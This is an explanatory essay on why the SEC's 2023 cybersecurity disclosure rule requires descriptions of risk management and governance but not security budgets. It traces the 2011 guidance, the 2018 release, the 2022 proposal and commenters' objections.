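# Why the 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule requires governance descriptions but not security budgets

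## What the rule requires companies to disclose

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets, adopted a cybersecurity disclosure rule on 26 July 2023 for registrants, the companies that must file public reports with it. The rule requires each company to describe once a year how it manages the risk of cyberattack and who oversees that work, and to report any serious incident within days of judging it serious. It does not require companies to disclose what they spend on security, and neither did the draft that the SEC published in March 2022. That draft listed eight risk management topics for companies to discuss. The closest to a budget was whether a company considered cyber risk when allocating capital, and the final rule omits that topic.

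### The SEC's disclosure system

Congress set up a system in the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 under which the SEC makes companies publish what investors need to judge an investment, but does not judge it for them. The adopting release, which contains the final cybersecurity rule and the reasons for it, quotes the Supreme Court's statement that these laws were meant to replace "caveat emptor" with "a philosophy of full disclosure" (SEC, 2023). The SEC applied the same approach to cyber risk and described its rule as "indifferent" to whether, and how far, a company chooses to manage that risk. A company with weak defences can therefore comply by describing its arrangements accurately.

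Form 10-K is the annual report, which covers a company's business, risks and audited accounts. Form 8-K is a short report on a single event, such as a change of auditor or the departure of a senior executive, and companies generally have four business days to file it. Regulation S-K contains detailed instructions, organized into numbered Items, for much of what goes into these filings. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chair Paul Atkins (2026) described it as the "central repository" for disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. The 2023 rule added Item 106 to Regulation S-K for the yearly description and Item 1.05 to Form 8-K for incidents.

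By the SEC's count, the rule affects about 7,300 companies that file on domestic forms and 1,174 foreign companies, which have parallel duties on separate forms. The agency exempted issuers of asset-backed securities because they are typically shells that hold loans or similar assets and run no information systems.

The SEC starts a rule of this kind with a proposing release, which sets out draft text and invites public comment. The commissioners then vote on a final text, and the draft is not binding before that vote. The adopting release responds to the comments and includes an economic analysis, because the statutes require the SEC to consider effects on efficiency, competition and capital formation. Changes to executive pay disclosure are now at the proposal stage. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), proposed in November 2026, allows 60 days for comment, and Morrison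 Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements stay in effect in the meantime.

The SEC adopted the cybersecurity rule sixteen months after proposing it on 9 March 2022. It took comments until 9 May, then reopened the comment period in October because a fault in its internet comment form had affected some submissions. By the time the reopened period closed on 1 November, the SEC had received more than 150 letters.

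### Materiality

Most of the duties in the rule apply only to what is "material". The SEC declined to write a special definition for cybersecurity and pointed companies to the Supreme Court's general test in securities law. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what companies must tell shareholders before a vote, the Court held that a fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder ...". In other words, the Court explained, disclosing the missing fact would have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available" to investors. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same standard to claims of fraud in share trading.

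The materiality test has no dollar threshold. Some commenters wanted one, such as a set percentage of revenue, but the SEC refused, reasoning that an incident can matter to investors without reaching any particular threshold. It gave the example of serious damage to a company's reputation, which may be hard to quantify. A data theft may likewise have little financial effect but still be material because of the harm to customers. Companies must weigh such qualitative factors together with financial ones, and the SEC repeated the Supreme Court's instruction to resolve doubts in favour of investors.

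### Item 106, the yearly description

Item 106 first defines a cybersecurity threat as any potential unauthorised occurrence that may harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the information in them. "Information systems" means electronic resources owned or used by the company, so the rule covers data on a rented cloud server. The SEC pointed out that without the word "used", a company could escape the rule by outsourcing all of its information technology.

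**Processes: Item 106(b)(1).** The company must describe how it spots, weighs and handles material cyber risks. The duty extends to its processes, "if any", and the description has to be detailed enough for a reasonable investor to follow. The text then lists three matters to address where they apply:

- whether and how the company has built these processes into its overall risk management;
- whether it engages assessors, consultants, auditors or other third parties in connection with them;
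- whether it has processes to oversee and identify the cyber risks that come with using outside service providers.

The list is not exhaustive, and a company must add whatever else a reasonable investor would need to understand its processes. The SEC wanted investors to know how much of a company's security capacity is in-house and how much is outsourced, which is about as close as the final text comes to covering the resources behind those processes. A company must disclose that it hires outsiders, but it need not name them or describe their services, and the paragraph does not require it to disclose the size of the contract or of its own security team.

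The words "if any" also mean that a company without cybersecurity policies does not have to say so. Several commenters wanted the SEC to require that statement so that investors would not have to guess what silence meant. The SEC declined, reasoning that investors can infer the lack of a process when a company discloses a material cyber risk elsewhere in its filings but describes no process for handling it.

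Item 106(b)(2) requires a company to state whether any risks from cybersecurity threats, including those resulting from past incidents, have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to do so, and if so how. This covers effects on business strategy, results of operations and financial condition. The disclosure may well include dollar amounts, but they measure the harm that cyber risk has done or probably will do, rather than what the company spends to guard against it.

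Item 106(c)(1) requires the company to describe how its board of directors oversees risks from cybersecurity threats. If a committee or subcommittee has that job, the company must identify it and explain how its members learn about the risks. Unlike the rule's paragraph on management, this one does not limit the description to material risks.

**Management: Item 106(c)(2).** The company describes management's role in assessing and managing its material cyber risks. The topics to address, again where they apply, are which positions or committees carry the responsibility and what relevant expertise those people have; how they keep informed about the prevention, detection, mitigation and remediation of incidents; and whether they report to the board or one of its committees. An instruction gives work experience, degrees and certifications as examples of expertise. The SEC expected that answers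 would typically show whether the company has a chief information security officer, the executive in charge of its security, and so it dropped a separate question on the point. (A proposed requirement to disclose the directors' own cybersecurity expertise also fell away.)

Item 106(d) requires companies to tag these disclosures in Inline XBRL, a format that lets software extract and compare passages across thousands of filings. In a footnote on tagging, the SEC said that the cybersecurity requirements "do not expressly require the disclosure of any quantitative values", but a company that chooses to include a number in its narrative must tag it.

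The text of Item 106 has not changed since it was adopted in 2023, according to the 16 June 2026 version in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*). It could still change, because the SEC is reviewing all of Regulation S-K, which includes Item 106. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (Atkins, 2026) opened that review for public comment in January.

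### Item 1.05, the incident report

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information they hold. A series of related occurrences counts as one incident, so a company cannot split a long campaign of small intrusions into pieces too minor to report. An incident can happen without an attacker, such as when a company exposes customer data by accident and someone gains unauthorised access to it.

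When a company determines that an incident is material, it must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing. It must also describe the incident's material or reasonably likely material impact on the company, including on its financial condition and results of operations. It may leave out technical details of its systems or planned response if publishing them would impede that response.

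A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, rather than of discovering it. To keep companies from stalling, an instruction requires them to make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay: putting off a board committee's meeting on the question beyond the time the committee normally takes to convene, or rewriting internal procedures to extend the deadlines for assessing an incident. If some of the required facts are still missing when the report is due, the company must say so in the report and file an amendment within four business days of having them.

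Only the US Attorney General can delay a report on security grounds, by determining that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifying the SEC in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can grant a final extension of up to 60 days, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days would require an exemptive order from the SEC. Telecommunications companies that must keep certain customer-data breaches quiet under a Federal Communications Commission rule may delay reporting for up to seven business days after notifying law enforcement.

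The SEC softened the penalties for missing the deadline because management must make the judgement quickly. A company that reports late does not lose the right to use Form S-3, a short form for registering new securities, and failure to file does not by itself count as securities fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule.

### When companies had to comply

The rule took effect on 5 September 2023, but its disclosure duties began later. The SEC gave smaller reporting companies an extra 180 days before they had to start reporting incidents. It gave them no extra time for Item 106, because that disclosure only describes arrangements a company already has.

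| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Item 106 description | Annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2023 |
| Item 1.05 reports, most companies | 18 December 2023 |
| Item 1.05 reports, smaller reporting companies | 15 June 2024 |
| Inline XBRL tagging of Item 106 | Annual reports for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2024 |
| Inline XBRL tagging of Item 1.05 | 18 December 2024 |

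### Process, spending and incidents

Tolland Freight, a hypothetical haulage company with $2 billion in yearly revenue, states in its Form 10-K that a chief information security officer with fifteen years in the field runs its security programme, that an outside firm tests its systems, and that the officer reports to the board's audit committee every quarter. The rule covers this kind of process disclosure, which describes how an organisation identifies, manages and oversees a risk. An investor learns who is responsible and that an outside firm checks the work, but can't tell from the description whether the security team has four people or forty.

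A spending disclosure would state how much Tolland spends on managing the risk, say $6 million last year, down from $9 million the year before. An investor would see that the company had cut its security spending by a third. The process description would not show the cut, because the officer, the outside firm and the quarterly meeting would all still be there. But the figure alone would not show whether Tolland had weakened its defences or had stopped paying for software it never needed.

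On Monday 3 March 2025, Tolland finds ransomware in its dispatch system, and its lorries stop for a week. On Thursday 13 March, management concludes that the incident is material because of the lost deliveries and the departure of two large customers. The Form 8-K is due on Wednesday 19 March, four business days after that decision and sixteen days after the discovery. Investors learn from it when the attack happened, how far it reached and what it will probably cost, but only after the harm is done. A competitor that has never suffered a material attack files no such report, whether its defences are excellent or it has been lucky.

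Tolland must publish the description of its programme and the report of the attack. Under Item 106 it can choose whether to disclose the $6 million, because the SEC left companies free to volunteer any quantitative measures they use in managing cyber risk.

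## From the 2011 guidance to the 2022 proposal

Item 106 does not require a company to discuss its security costs, but an older rule, Item 303 of Regulation S-K, can. Item 303 governs management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of the annual report in which executives explain the company's results. They must cover any event, trend or uncertainty reasonably likely to have a material effect on results, liquidity or financial condition. Item 303 did not mention cybersecurity, but the SEC's staff in 2011 and its commissioners in 2018 explained how it applied to the subject. Both listed the cost of protection among the things a company might have to discuss.

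### The 2011 staff guidance

In 2011, five US senators, including John D. Rockefeller and Mark Warner, wrote to the SEC inviting guidance on cyber disclosure. The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, whose staff review company filings, then issued *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011), dated 13 October. JD Supra (2011) described it as an apparent response to the senators, at least in part. The guidance had little formal weight, as the staff stated that it was not a rule and that the commissioners had neither approved nor disapproved it. The staff argued that although no disclosure requirement mentioned cyber risk, several could oblige a company to disclose it, as with any other business risk.

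The staff dealt with protection costs mainly under MD&A. If an attack is reasonably likely to raise those costs, the company should discuss the possible increase, "including the amount and duration of the expected costs, if material". If an attack causes no loss of intellectual property but leads the company to increase its protection spending materially, the company should note the increase. Both examples involve an attack, but the general test also covers costs that arise from the risk of future incidents. A company that had never been attacked could therefore still have something to discuss, though the staff gave no example of one.

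The SEC staff said less about protection costs under risk factors, the part of the annual report that lists what makes the shares speculative or risky. They said a company deciding whether to include cyber risk there should consider how likely an incident is, how much it could cost, and whether its preventative actions are adequate for its industry. They suggested what the company might disclose, including the functions it outsources, its past incidents and what they cost, and its insurance cover, but they did not list the cost of running its defences.

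The staff acknowledged that companies may spend heavily on prevention. They pointed to the accounting standard on when a company can capitalise spending on internal software, which means recording it as an asset and spreading the cost over several years. They did not ask companies to report security spending on a separate line, so investors could not expect to find the total in the accounts.

### The 2018 interpretive release

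Six years later, the commissioners issued their own guidance. In an interpretive release, which explains existing rules rather than adding to them, the SEC (2018) expanded on the staff's views and added advice on cybersecurity policies and on insider trading around breaches. Mazor and Herrygers (2018), in *In the Spirit of Full Cybersecurity Disclosure*, judged that the release largely refreshed the 2011 guidance and created no new disclosure obligations. All the commissioners formally supported it, though Dechert's *Newsflash* reported that some had reservations.

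The release went further than the staff had in addressing costs. It gave companies eight issues to consider when writing risk factors, and two of them concern the cost of protection. One is the adequacy of preventative actions and "the associated costs". The other is the cost of maintaining protections, including insurance and payments to service providers where these apply.

In its 2018 guidance on MD&A, the SEC wrote that "the cost of ongoing cybersecurity efforts (including enhancements to existing efforts)" could inform a company's analysis, and that companies may also consider the costs of preventative measures and of maintaining insurance. Unlike the staff's 2011 examples, this discussion of costs did not assume an attack. But the wording was softer. The staff had written that a company "should note" a material increase in spending after an attack, whereas the commissioners wrote that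 costs "could" matter to the analysis and that it "would be helpful" to consider the risk factor issues.

The 2018 release also covered governance. Item 407(h) of Regulation S-K already required companies to describe the board's role in risk oversight, and the SEC said this description should include oversight of cyber risk where that risk is material. By 2018, the SEC had published guidance on disclosing both board oversight and security costs under general rules, where material. In 2022, it proposed a specific requirement to disclose board oversight but did not propose one for security costs.

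### When security spending becomes material

A manufacturer with $150 million of operating income (profit from its business before interest and tax) might raise its security spending from $20 million to $50 million. If nothing else changes, the extra $30 million cuts operating income by 20%, to $120 million. Investors will want to know why profits fell and whether the new spending will continue. The manufacturer probably has a trend to discuss under Item 303, and it would struggle to explain the fall without giving some idea of how much more it spent on security.

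A large bank with $40 billion of operating income might spend $1 billion on security one year and $1.03 billion the next. Its security budget is about twenty times the manufacturer's and rose by the same $30 million. But that increase is less than 0.1% of the bank's operating income, so the bank probably has no trend to discuss.

In 2018 the SEC, citing *Basic v. Levinson*, wrote that companies judging materiality should weigh the probability of an event against its likely size. The test has no fixed threshold, so a 20% effect on income strongly suggests materiality but does not establish it. A much smaller effect could be material at a company close to breaching the terms of a loan.

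Tolland, the haulage company, would probably not have to disclose its $3 million cut under Item 303, because the saving is unlikely to be material to the results of a company with $2 billion in revenue. Yet an investor worried about an attack would want to know about that cut far more than about a bank's steady billion in security spending. Item 303 concerns the effect of spending on a company's finances, so a company that spends too little on security may have nothing to report under it until an attack succeeds. The 2018 advice on the adequacy of preventative actions is closer to the investor's concern, but under it the company judges the adequacy of its own actions and doesn't have to give a figure.

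The SEC's view of security spending may partly explain why the rule doesn't require companies to disclose their security budgets. The 2011 guidance, the 2018 release and the 2022 proposal all list increased protection costs among the harmful consequences of an attack, alongside lost revenue, litigation and damage to reputation. On that view, security spending is mainly a burden on shareholders, who should be told when it grows large. Spending can also indicate how seriously a company takes the risk, but the guidance gave that much less attention.

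### Why the SEC wanted a rule

The guidance changed what companies filed. The 2018 release cites a report by the insurance broker Willis, which found that about 88% of public Fortune 500 companies and about 78% of the next 500 included a cyber risk factor in annual reports filed in 2012. By 2015, more than 88% of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, did so. The SEC (2022) accepted in its proposing release that disclosure had improved since 2011 but argued that it was still inconsistent, hard to find and often late.

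The SEC's staff searched every domestic annual report filed in 2020 for mentions of cybersecurity and found them in the reports of 4,272 of 6,634 companies (64%). The companies that didn't mention it were much smaller, with average assets of $893 million, compared with $14.1 billion for the others. Disclosures of incidents varied widely. Some companies estimated the cost and explained whether the incident was material, while others did neither. Most companies that disclosed an incident in 2021 did not describe how they oversaw cyber risk or what policies they had.

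Companies also put the information in different places. For the annual reports that discussed cybersecurity, the SEC calculated the share that did so in each section. The shares add up to more than 100% because some reports discussed it in several sections.

| Section of the annual report | Share of reports discussing cybersecurity there |
|---|---|
| Risk factors | 94.3% |
| Description of business | 20.5% |
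| Cautions about forward-looking statements | 16.3% |
| MD&A | 10.0% |
| Directors, officers and governance | 3.4% |
| Financial statements | 2.8% |

A material rise in security spending would belong in MD&A, where only a tenth of these reports mentioned cybersecurity. The count doesn't separate protection costs from other topics, so the share that discussed spending was probably smaller. The low share is weak evidence that companies were hiding these costs, because many, like the bank above, may have had no material trend to report. But it does mean that disclosures under Item 303 gave investors little to compare across companies.

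The SEC used figures on timing from the data firm Audit Analytics. In 2020, companies took an average of 44 days to discover a breach and another 53 days to disclose it, although the median for disclosure was 37 days. Companies filed 74,098 Form 8-Ks that year, 40 of which reported material cybersecurity incidents. Audit Analytics counted 117 breaches disclosed by public companies in the same year. The 117 breaches and the 40 filings are not directly comparable, because some of the breaches were presumably immaterial and companies could also report them in other filings or in press releases.

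The evidence that companies were concealing material incidents was less direct. The SEC admitted that it could not determine how many such incidents were disclosed late or not at all. Its staff had seen press reports of incidents that did not appear in the companies' filings. It also cited a 2018 study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, who found signs that managers withhold information about cyberattacks, particularly the more severe ones.

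Much of the variation in companies' disclosures was arguably appropriate. In 2018 the SEC told companies to tailor their disclosure and avoid generic language, and it endorsed "a company-by-company approach". A hospital chain with millions of patient records should disclose something different from a quarry company, which may be right to disclose nothing. If companies judge materiality case by case, their filings will differ, and a standard list of topics could encourage them to fill in a form instead of thinking about their own risks.

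This objection works fairly well against the 64% figure, especially because the silent companies were so much smaller. It works less well against the complaint about location, because companies can judge what is material case by case without making investors search half a dozen sections for the result. It also does not explain why so many companies that had just disclosed an incident said nothing about how they managed the risk. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it maintained that disclosure would not become uniform and easy to find without new requirements. One commenter who agreed called the existing disclosures "scattered and unpredictable".

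In its proposing release, the SEC also noted that a company's share price may be positively correlated with its investment in certain cybersecurity technology. From this and other research on share prices, the SEC concluded that investors would find it useful to know "whether and how" a company was managing its cyber risks. The same evidence could have supported asking how much companies invested, but the SEC did not propose that.

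### What Item 106 would have required

The draft of Item 106(b) called for a description of a company's policies and procedures, if it had any, for identifying and managing cyber risks. It then listed eight matters to discuss where they applied:

1. whether the company has a programme for assessing cyber risk, and what the programme involves;
2. whether it uses assessors, consultants, auditors or other outsiders in that programme;
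3. whether it has policies for the risks that come with outside service providers, including how cyber risk affects its choice of provider and what protections it writes into contracts;
4. whether it takes steps to prevent and detect incidents and to limit their effects;
5. whether it has plans for keeping the business running, and for recovery, if an incident occurs;
6. whether past incidents have led it to change its governance, policies or technology;
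7. whether cyber risks and incidents have affected its results or financial condition, or are reasonably likely to, and how;
8. whether it considers cyber risk in its business strategy, financial planning and capital allocation, and how.

The item on results and financial condition concerned the cost of cyber risk to a company, which in practice is mostly the harm from attacks. The item on capital allocation, which the final rule omits, related more closely to security spending. As an example, the SEC described a company that depends on collecting sensitive customer data and so considers raising capital to invest in better protection, stronger infrastructure or staff training. Another company might respond to the same risk by collecting less data. The SEC thought investors should know about such choices because they affect a company's finances and its exposure to later attacks.

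Even so, a company could have answered without giving a figure. It might have written that its finance committee reviews cyber risk every year before approving capital projects. An investor would have learned that the committee considers cyber risk, but not whether it approved $1 million or $100 million.

The governance paragraphs went into more detail. For the board, the draft of Item 106(c)(1) covered:

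- whether the whole board, particular directors or a committee oversees cyber risk;
- how the board learns about the risk and how often it discusses it;
- whether and how the board considers cyber risk as part of business strategy, risk management and financial oversight.

For management, the draft of Item 106(c)(2) covered:

- which positions or committees measure and manage the risk, and what expertise those people have;
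- whether the company has a chief information security officer or an equivalent, whom that person reports to, and what expertise he or she has;
- how the people responsible keep track of efforts to prevent, detect and repair the damage from incidents;
- whether and how often they report to the board.

A separate provision, proposed Item 407(j), would have covered the directors' own cybersecurity expertise. Like the final rule, the proposal would not have required companies to disclose the size of their security staff or budget.

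In its economic analysis, the SEC suggested that the disclosures might lead companies to put more resources into managing cyber risk, even though the rule would not require them to. It also thought that companies which had invested little in security might invest more to compete with those that could describe strong programmes. Investors would have had trouble checking either prediction from the new disclosures, because no company would have had to publish its security spending before or after the change.

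### Small incidents that add up

Item 106(d), which now covers data tagging, dealt with incidents in the draft. One part would have made companies update earlier incident reports in their quarterly and annual filings. The SEC replaced this with updates in an amended Form 8-K. The other part, Item 106(d)(2), covered incidents that were individually immaterial but became material in the aggregate. A company would have had to disclose them in its report for the period in which it determined they were material together, stating when it discovered them, what they involved, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, how they had affected its operations, and whether it had fixed the problem.

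The SEC had in mind an attacker who makes many small, continuous intrusions into the same company, which could matter to investors together even if no single one did. Some commenters supported the idea for the same reason, and one pointed to skilled intruders who remove data or intellectual property over a long period.

Many others thought it unworkable. They argued that companies have too many minor events to realistically report them all to senior management, and that keeping and analysing the records would cost too much. One supporter of the requirement also warned that a strict reading could produce so many reports that they would become "meaningless for shareholders". Several commenters asked the SEC to limit the requirement to related incidents, such as those by the same attacker or through the same weakness. Others wanted a time limit, such as one or two years.

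The SEC dropped Item 106(d)(2) in 2023. It accepted that the provision might be hard to distinguish from Item 1.05 or force companies to build extensive controls to monitor every trivial event. Instead, it widened the definition of a cybersecurity incident to include a series of related occurrences, which can include attacks by several people exploiting the same weakness.

The change sped up reporting of connected incidents. Under the draft, a company could have waited for its next quarterly or annual report, but a material series now triggers a Form 8-K. Unconnected incidents do not count as a series. If different attackers exploit different weaknesses in ten incidents that cost a company $2 million each, the company need not file under Item 1.05, even if a single $20 million loss would have been material. It might still have to discuss the combined effect in its annual report under Item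 106(b)(2) or Item 303.

### What the SEC asked commenters

In the proposing release, the SEC asked the public forty numbered questions about the planned disclosures, three of which concerned possible harm to a company's defences. It asked whether incident reports could expose companies to further attacks, and whether the Item 106 descriptions could weaken a company's defences or draw attention to its lack of policies. It asked a similar question about disclosing directors' expertise.

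The SEC did not ask in any of the forty questions whether companies should disclose their security budgets, the size of their security teams or the share of revenue they spend on protection. In one question, it did ask whether the expected cost of an incident should determine when a company must report it, with a threshold set as a precise amount or as a percentage of assets, equity, revenue or income. A commenter who wanted budgets disclosed would have had to raise the idea under a general question about whether Item 106 should cover anything else.

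## The objection that disclosure would help attackers

In its proposal, the SEC asked whether the Item 106 descriptions could weaken a company's defences, and many commenters replied that they could. The adopting release lists 27 letters that raised this objection to Item 106(b), the paragraph on risk management. Most came from trade associations, including SIFMA, which represents securities firms, and a group of financial associations led by the Bank Policy Institute. Senator Rob Portman also objected, as did Federated Hermes, an asset manager that would have read the new disclosures as an investor.

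These commenters worried about disclosing whether a company has cybersecurity policies, how it responds to incidents, what it changed after earlier ones, and how it uses outside service providers. The SEC does not record any of them objecting to disclosing security budgets. The SEC had not proposed requiring that, so they had no particular reason to mention it.

### How a filing could help an attacker

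The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), one of the 27 objectors, argued that the proposed descriptions could give criminals and hostile governments a "roadmap" for attacks. Filings are public, so attackers can read whatever a company tells investors there about its defences. The worry dates back at least to the 2011 staff guidance, when Roland Trope and Sarah Jane Hughes asked in an article whether the guidance would help investors or cyber-thieves more.

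Attackers can combine facts that look harmless separately, so a disclosure could help them even if it reveals no obvious secret. "Almost any public detail can provide clues to malicious actors," the Chamber wrote about incident reports, and the same reasoning applies to annual descriptions. Suppose Tolland, the hypothetical haulage company, states that its recovery plan relies on backups at a particular outside firm. An attacker who learned from a job advertisement which software that firm uses would have a good idea of how to destroy the backups before encrypting Tolland's dispatch system.

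The Chamber pointed to a precedent in electricity regulation. In 2019, the staffs of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces standards for the power grid, proposed publishing the names of companies that had violated cybersecurity standards, along with limited other information. In 2020, they decided instead to keep the violation filings entirely confidential, and the reliability corporation stopped posting even redacted versions. The staffs told commenters who had argued that attackers probably knew much of the information already that publishing more of it could still help attackers "to aggregate and analyze data related to cyber system weaknesses".

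This precedent supports the Chamber's view of the risk, but it is weaker evidence about the benefit of disclosure. The energy staffs saw little to gain from publication because the regulators enforce the standards with penalties and the public has no statutory role in the process. The securities disclosure system exists to inform investors, and that benefit might justify a risk that was not worth taking to embarrass a utility.

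The Chamber also asked the SEC how much detail it wanted. In 2018, the SEC had assured companies that they need not publish technical information that would make their systems easier to attack. The Chamber went through the five functions in a widely used framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and asked what a company would have to reveal under each. It asked, for example, whether a company would have to name its most critical assets or explain how it spots intruders. The Chamber thought the rule was dangerous if it required such details, and otherwise wanted to know what the SEC was asking for that the 2018 guidance did not already cover.

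The SEC had a reasonable case that a rule could produce useful information without any technical detail, because most companies that disclosed an incident in 2021 had not described their oversight of cyber risk at all. But the Chamber of Commerce had some grounds for concern, because the draft rule covered prevention, detection and recovery without making clear how much companies had to disclose.

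Another commenter opposed requiring companies to disclose that they had no cybersecurity policies, because "a threat actor may target registrants they perceive to have unsophisticated cybersecurity programs". To choose a target this way, an attacker needs only a sign that one company is weaker than another, not technical details. This objection would apply to budgets more easily than the others in the SEC's summary, because a low budget could be such a sign.

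### The case for telling investors

The SEC lists 14 letters in support of Item 106(b), including those from CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees; Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network; Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation; and the North American Securities Administrators Association, whose members are state and provincial securities regulators. Supporters argued that investors needed the information to assess a company's risks. PRI complained that existing disclosures did not let investors judge whether companies had "adequate governance structures and measures in place".

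NASAA and other commenters wanted companies without cybersecurity policies to say so, and NASAA also wanted them to explain why. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee also wanted companies to disclose a lack of policies, arguing that the vast majority of investors would consider a complete absence of cybersecurity governance "overwhelmingly material".

The SEC does not record a point-by-point reply from these supporters to the security objection, but NASAA's position conflicts directly with the argument about choosing victims. A company with no security policies is the one attackers would most like to find and the one investors most need to know about. If the company does not disclose that it has none, it is still vulnerable, and its shareholders bear a risk they cannot see. But those shareholders also lose money if an admission in the annual report leads to an attack. Which consideration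 matters more depends on how much attackers learn from a filing that they could not find out by probing the company's systems.

Some commenters in each camp agreed with the other on specific points. The Information Technology Industry Council was among the 27 objectors, but it agreed with NASAA that companies without policies should have to say so. Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, supported Item 106(b) in general but opposed asking companies what they had changed after past incidents, because it thought the answers would undermine security. (Several supporters, including Tenable, sell security products or ratings, so they had a commercial interest in companies paying more attention to security.) PRI and the accountants' institute AICPA supported the proposed level of detail on service providers, while the Chamber, SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute's group wanted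 only high-level information.

### What commenters said about security resources

The draft's item on capital allocation was the obvious one for commenters to criticize if they objected to disclosures about money. The Chamber opposed the whole proposal, but it listed this item with the others and did not specifically criticize it. It did write two paragraphs about the danger of disclosing contracts and controls for service providers.

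In the body of its letter, the Chamber mentioned budgets once, complaining that overlapping rules "splinter organizations' risk management budgets". It used the word "resources" when arguing that companies should deal with incidents instead of paperwork. It also cited "a surge of business and government investments and innovations" in cybersecurity when arguing that companies were already managing the risk well. That remark described the whole economy and revealed nothing about any one company. But the Chamber was treating investment as evidence of effort, which is roughly why an investor might want to know a company's security budget.

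The SEC recorded no request to add security spending to the disclosures in Item 106. Among the rule's supporters, PRI came closest to asking for disclosure of resources. It asked the SEC to require a description of cybersecurity training for managers and staff, because policies depend on staff to carry them out. The SEC declined and left companies free to volunteer the information. Even if it had agreed, a company could have described its training without saying what it cost or how many people attended. Other commenters wanted companies to quantify their exposure to cyber risk, which is different from what they spend to reduce it.

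This is limited evidence, because the SEC was condensing more than 150 letters and may have left out a passing remark, and because commenters mostly respond to what an agency has proposed. Had the SEC proposed budget disclosure, many of the 27 objectors would probably have opposed it, and some would probably have said that it helped attackers. But the SEC had already left budgets out of its draft when these letters arrived, so their warnings about security cannot explain that decision. At most, the warnings could have discouraged the SEC from adding a budget requirement later.

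### What the SEC cut in response

The SEC accepted part of the objection. It agreed that extensive disclosure of how a company plans for, defends against and responds to attacks "has the potential to advantage threat actors", and it removed or narrowed several of the eight matters in the draft of Item 106(b).

| Matter in the draft | Final rule | SEC's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on outside service providers, including selection and contracts | Keeps a shorter version | Commenters wanted only high-level disclosure |
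| Steps to prevent and detect incidents | Omits it | Concerns about security and level of detail |
| Continuity and recovery plans | Omits it | Concerns about security and level of detail |
| Changes made after past incidents | Omits it | Concerns about security and level of detail |
| Cyber risk in strategy, financial planning and capital allocation | Omits it | None in the passage explaining the other cuts |

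The missing explanation in the last row matters because capital allocation was the draft item closest to security spending. The SEC explained what it did with the items on service providers, prevention, recovery, past incidents and financial effects, but it did not mention capital allocation in that passage. It also dropped a similar question about whether the board considers cyber risk in its financial oversight, saying it wanted less granular disclosure. Neither explanation suggests that the SEC thought attackers could exploit information about capital allocation.

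The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with "processes" throughout Item 106(b). It wanted to avoid prompting companies to disclose operational details that attackers could use, and it thought the new word would also cover practices that companies had never formally written down. The SEC expected the final rule's reasonable-investor standard to discourage companies from disclosing details investors do not need.

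The SEC also cited security as its reason for not making companies name their outside security firms or describe those firms' services, as some commenters had asked. It did not accept a suggestion from the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, that companies be allowed to skip describing their risk assessment programmes if they confirmed that they follow best practices, because no single set of practices had wide acceptance.

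The SEC made similar changes to the draft incident report, which would have required a company to state, among other details, whether the incident was continuing and whether the company had fixed the problem. Commenters warned that a report during an attack could tip off the intruder, and that news of an unrepaired weakness could attract other attackers, who might also target other companies that used the same supplier. One commenter thought the rule could discourage companies from sharing information about threats, for fear that it would later be used to question their disclosure decisions. The SEC dropped the question about repairs and focused the report on the incident's material impact.

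Even after these cuts, the SEC acknowledged in its economic analysis that the Item 106 descriptions could show attackers which companies had weak processes and help them choose targets. It adopted the descriptions anyway because it considered them important to investors. A similar risk from publishing security budgets would therefore not automatically have ruled out requiring them.

### Studies of disclosure and later breaches

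The SEC cited two academic studies on whether more detailed disclosure leads to more attacks. The earlier one, *The Association Between the Disclosure and the Realization of Information Security Risk Factors* (2013), by Tawei Wang, Karthik Kannan and Jackie Rees Ulmer, compared what companies wrote about security risks in their annual reports with later press reports of breaches. Wang, Rees and Kannan described the method in a 2009 working paper of the same title.

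The researchers searched four national newspapers and two technology news sites for breaches at listed companies between 1997 and 2008, and found 101 usable cases at 62 companies. They collected 43 passages on security risk from the annual reports published just before those breaches. They then randomly picked 62 companies with no reported breach in the period, took one annual report from each, and found another 34 passages. Software sorted the 77 passages by vocabulary, and a decision tree (a model that classifies cases using a series of branching rules) used the result to predict which passages preceded a breach.

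The model classified about 77% of the passages correctly. Guessing "breach" for every passage would have been right 56% of the time, because 43 of the 77 came from breached companies. The passages fell into two groups. In one, companies used words about action, such as "prevent" and "implement", and about three quarters of the passages were not followed by a reported breach. In the other, companies relied on general nouns such as "disaster" and "failure", and about 80% were followed by a breach.

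Wang and colleagues found fewer breaches among companies that described their defences, which is the opposite of what you might expect if such descriptions invited attacks. But the finding doesn't show that describing defences is safe. Companies with good security have more to describe, and they probably suffer fewer breaches because their security is good. Their disclosures could still help attackers a little without the results showing it. When the researchers added companies that had disclosed no security risks at all, the model grouped them with the companies that had few breaches. An opponent of disclosure could cite that as evidence that silence protects companies, but these companies may have disclosed nothing because they faced little risk. The sample was also small and included only breaches reported in the press.

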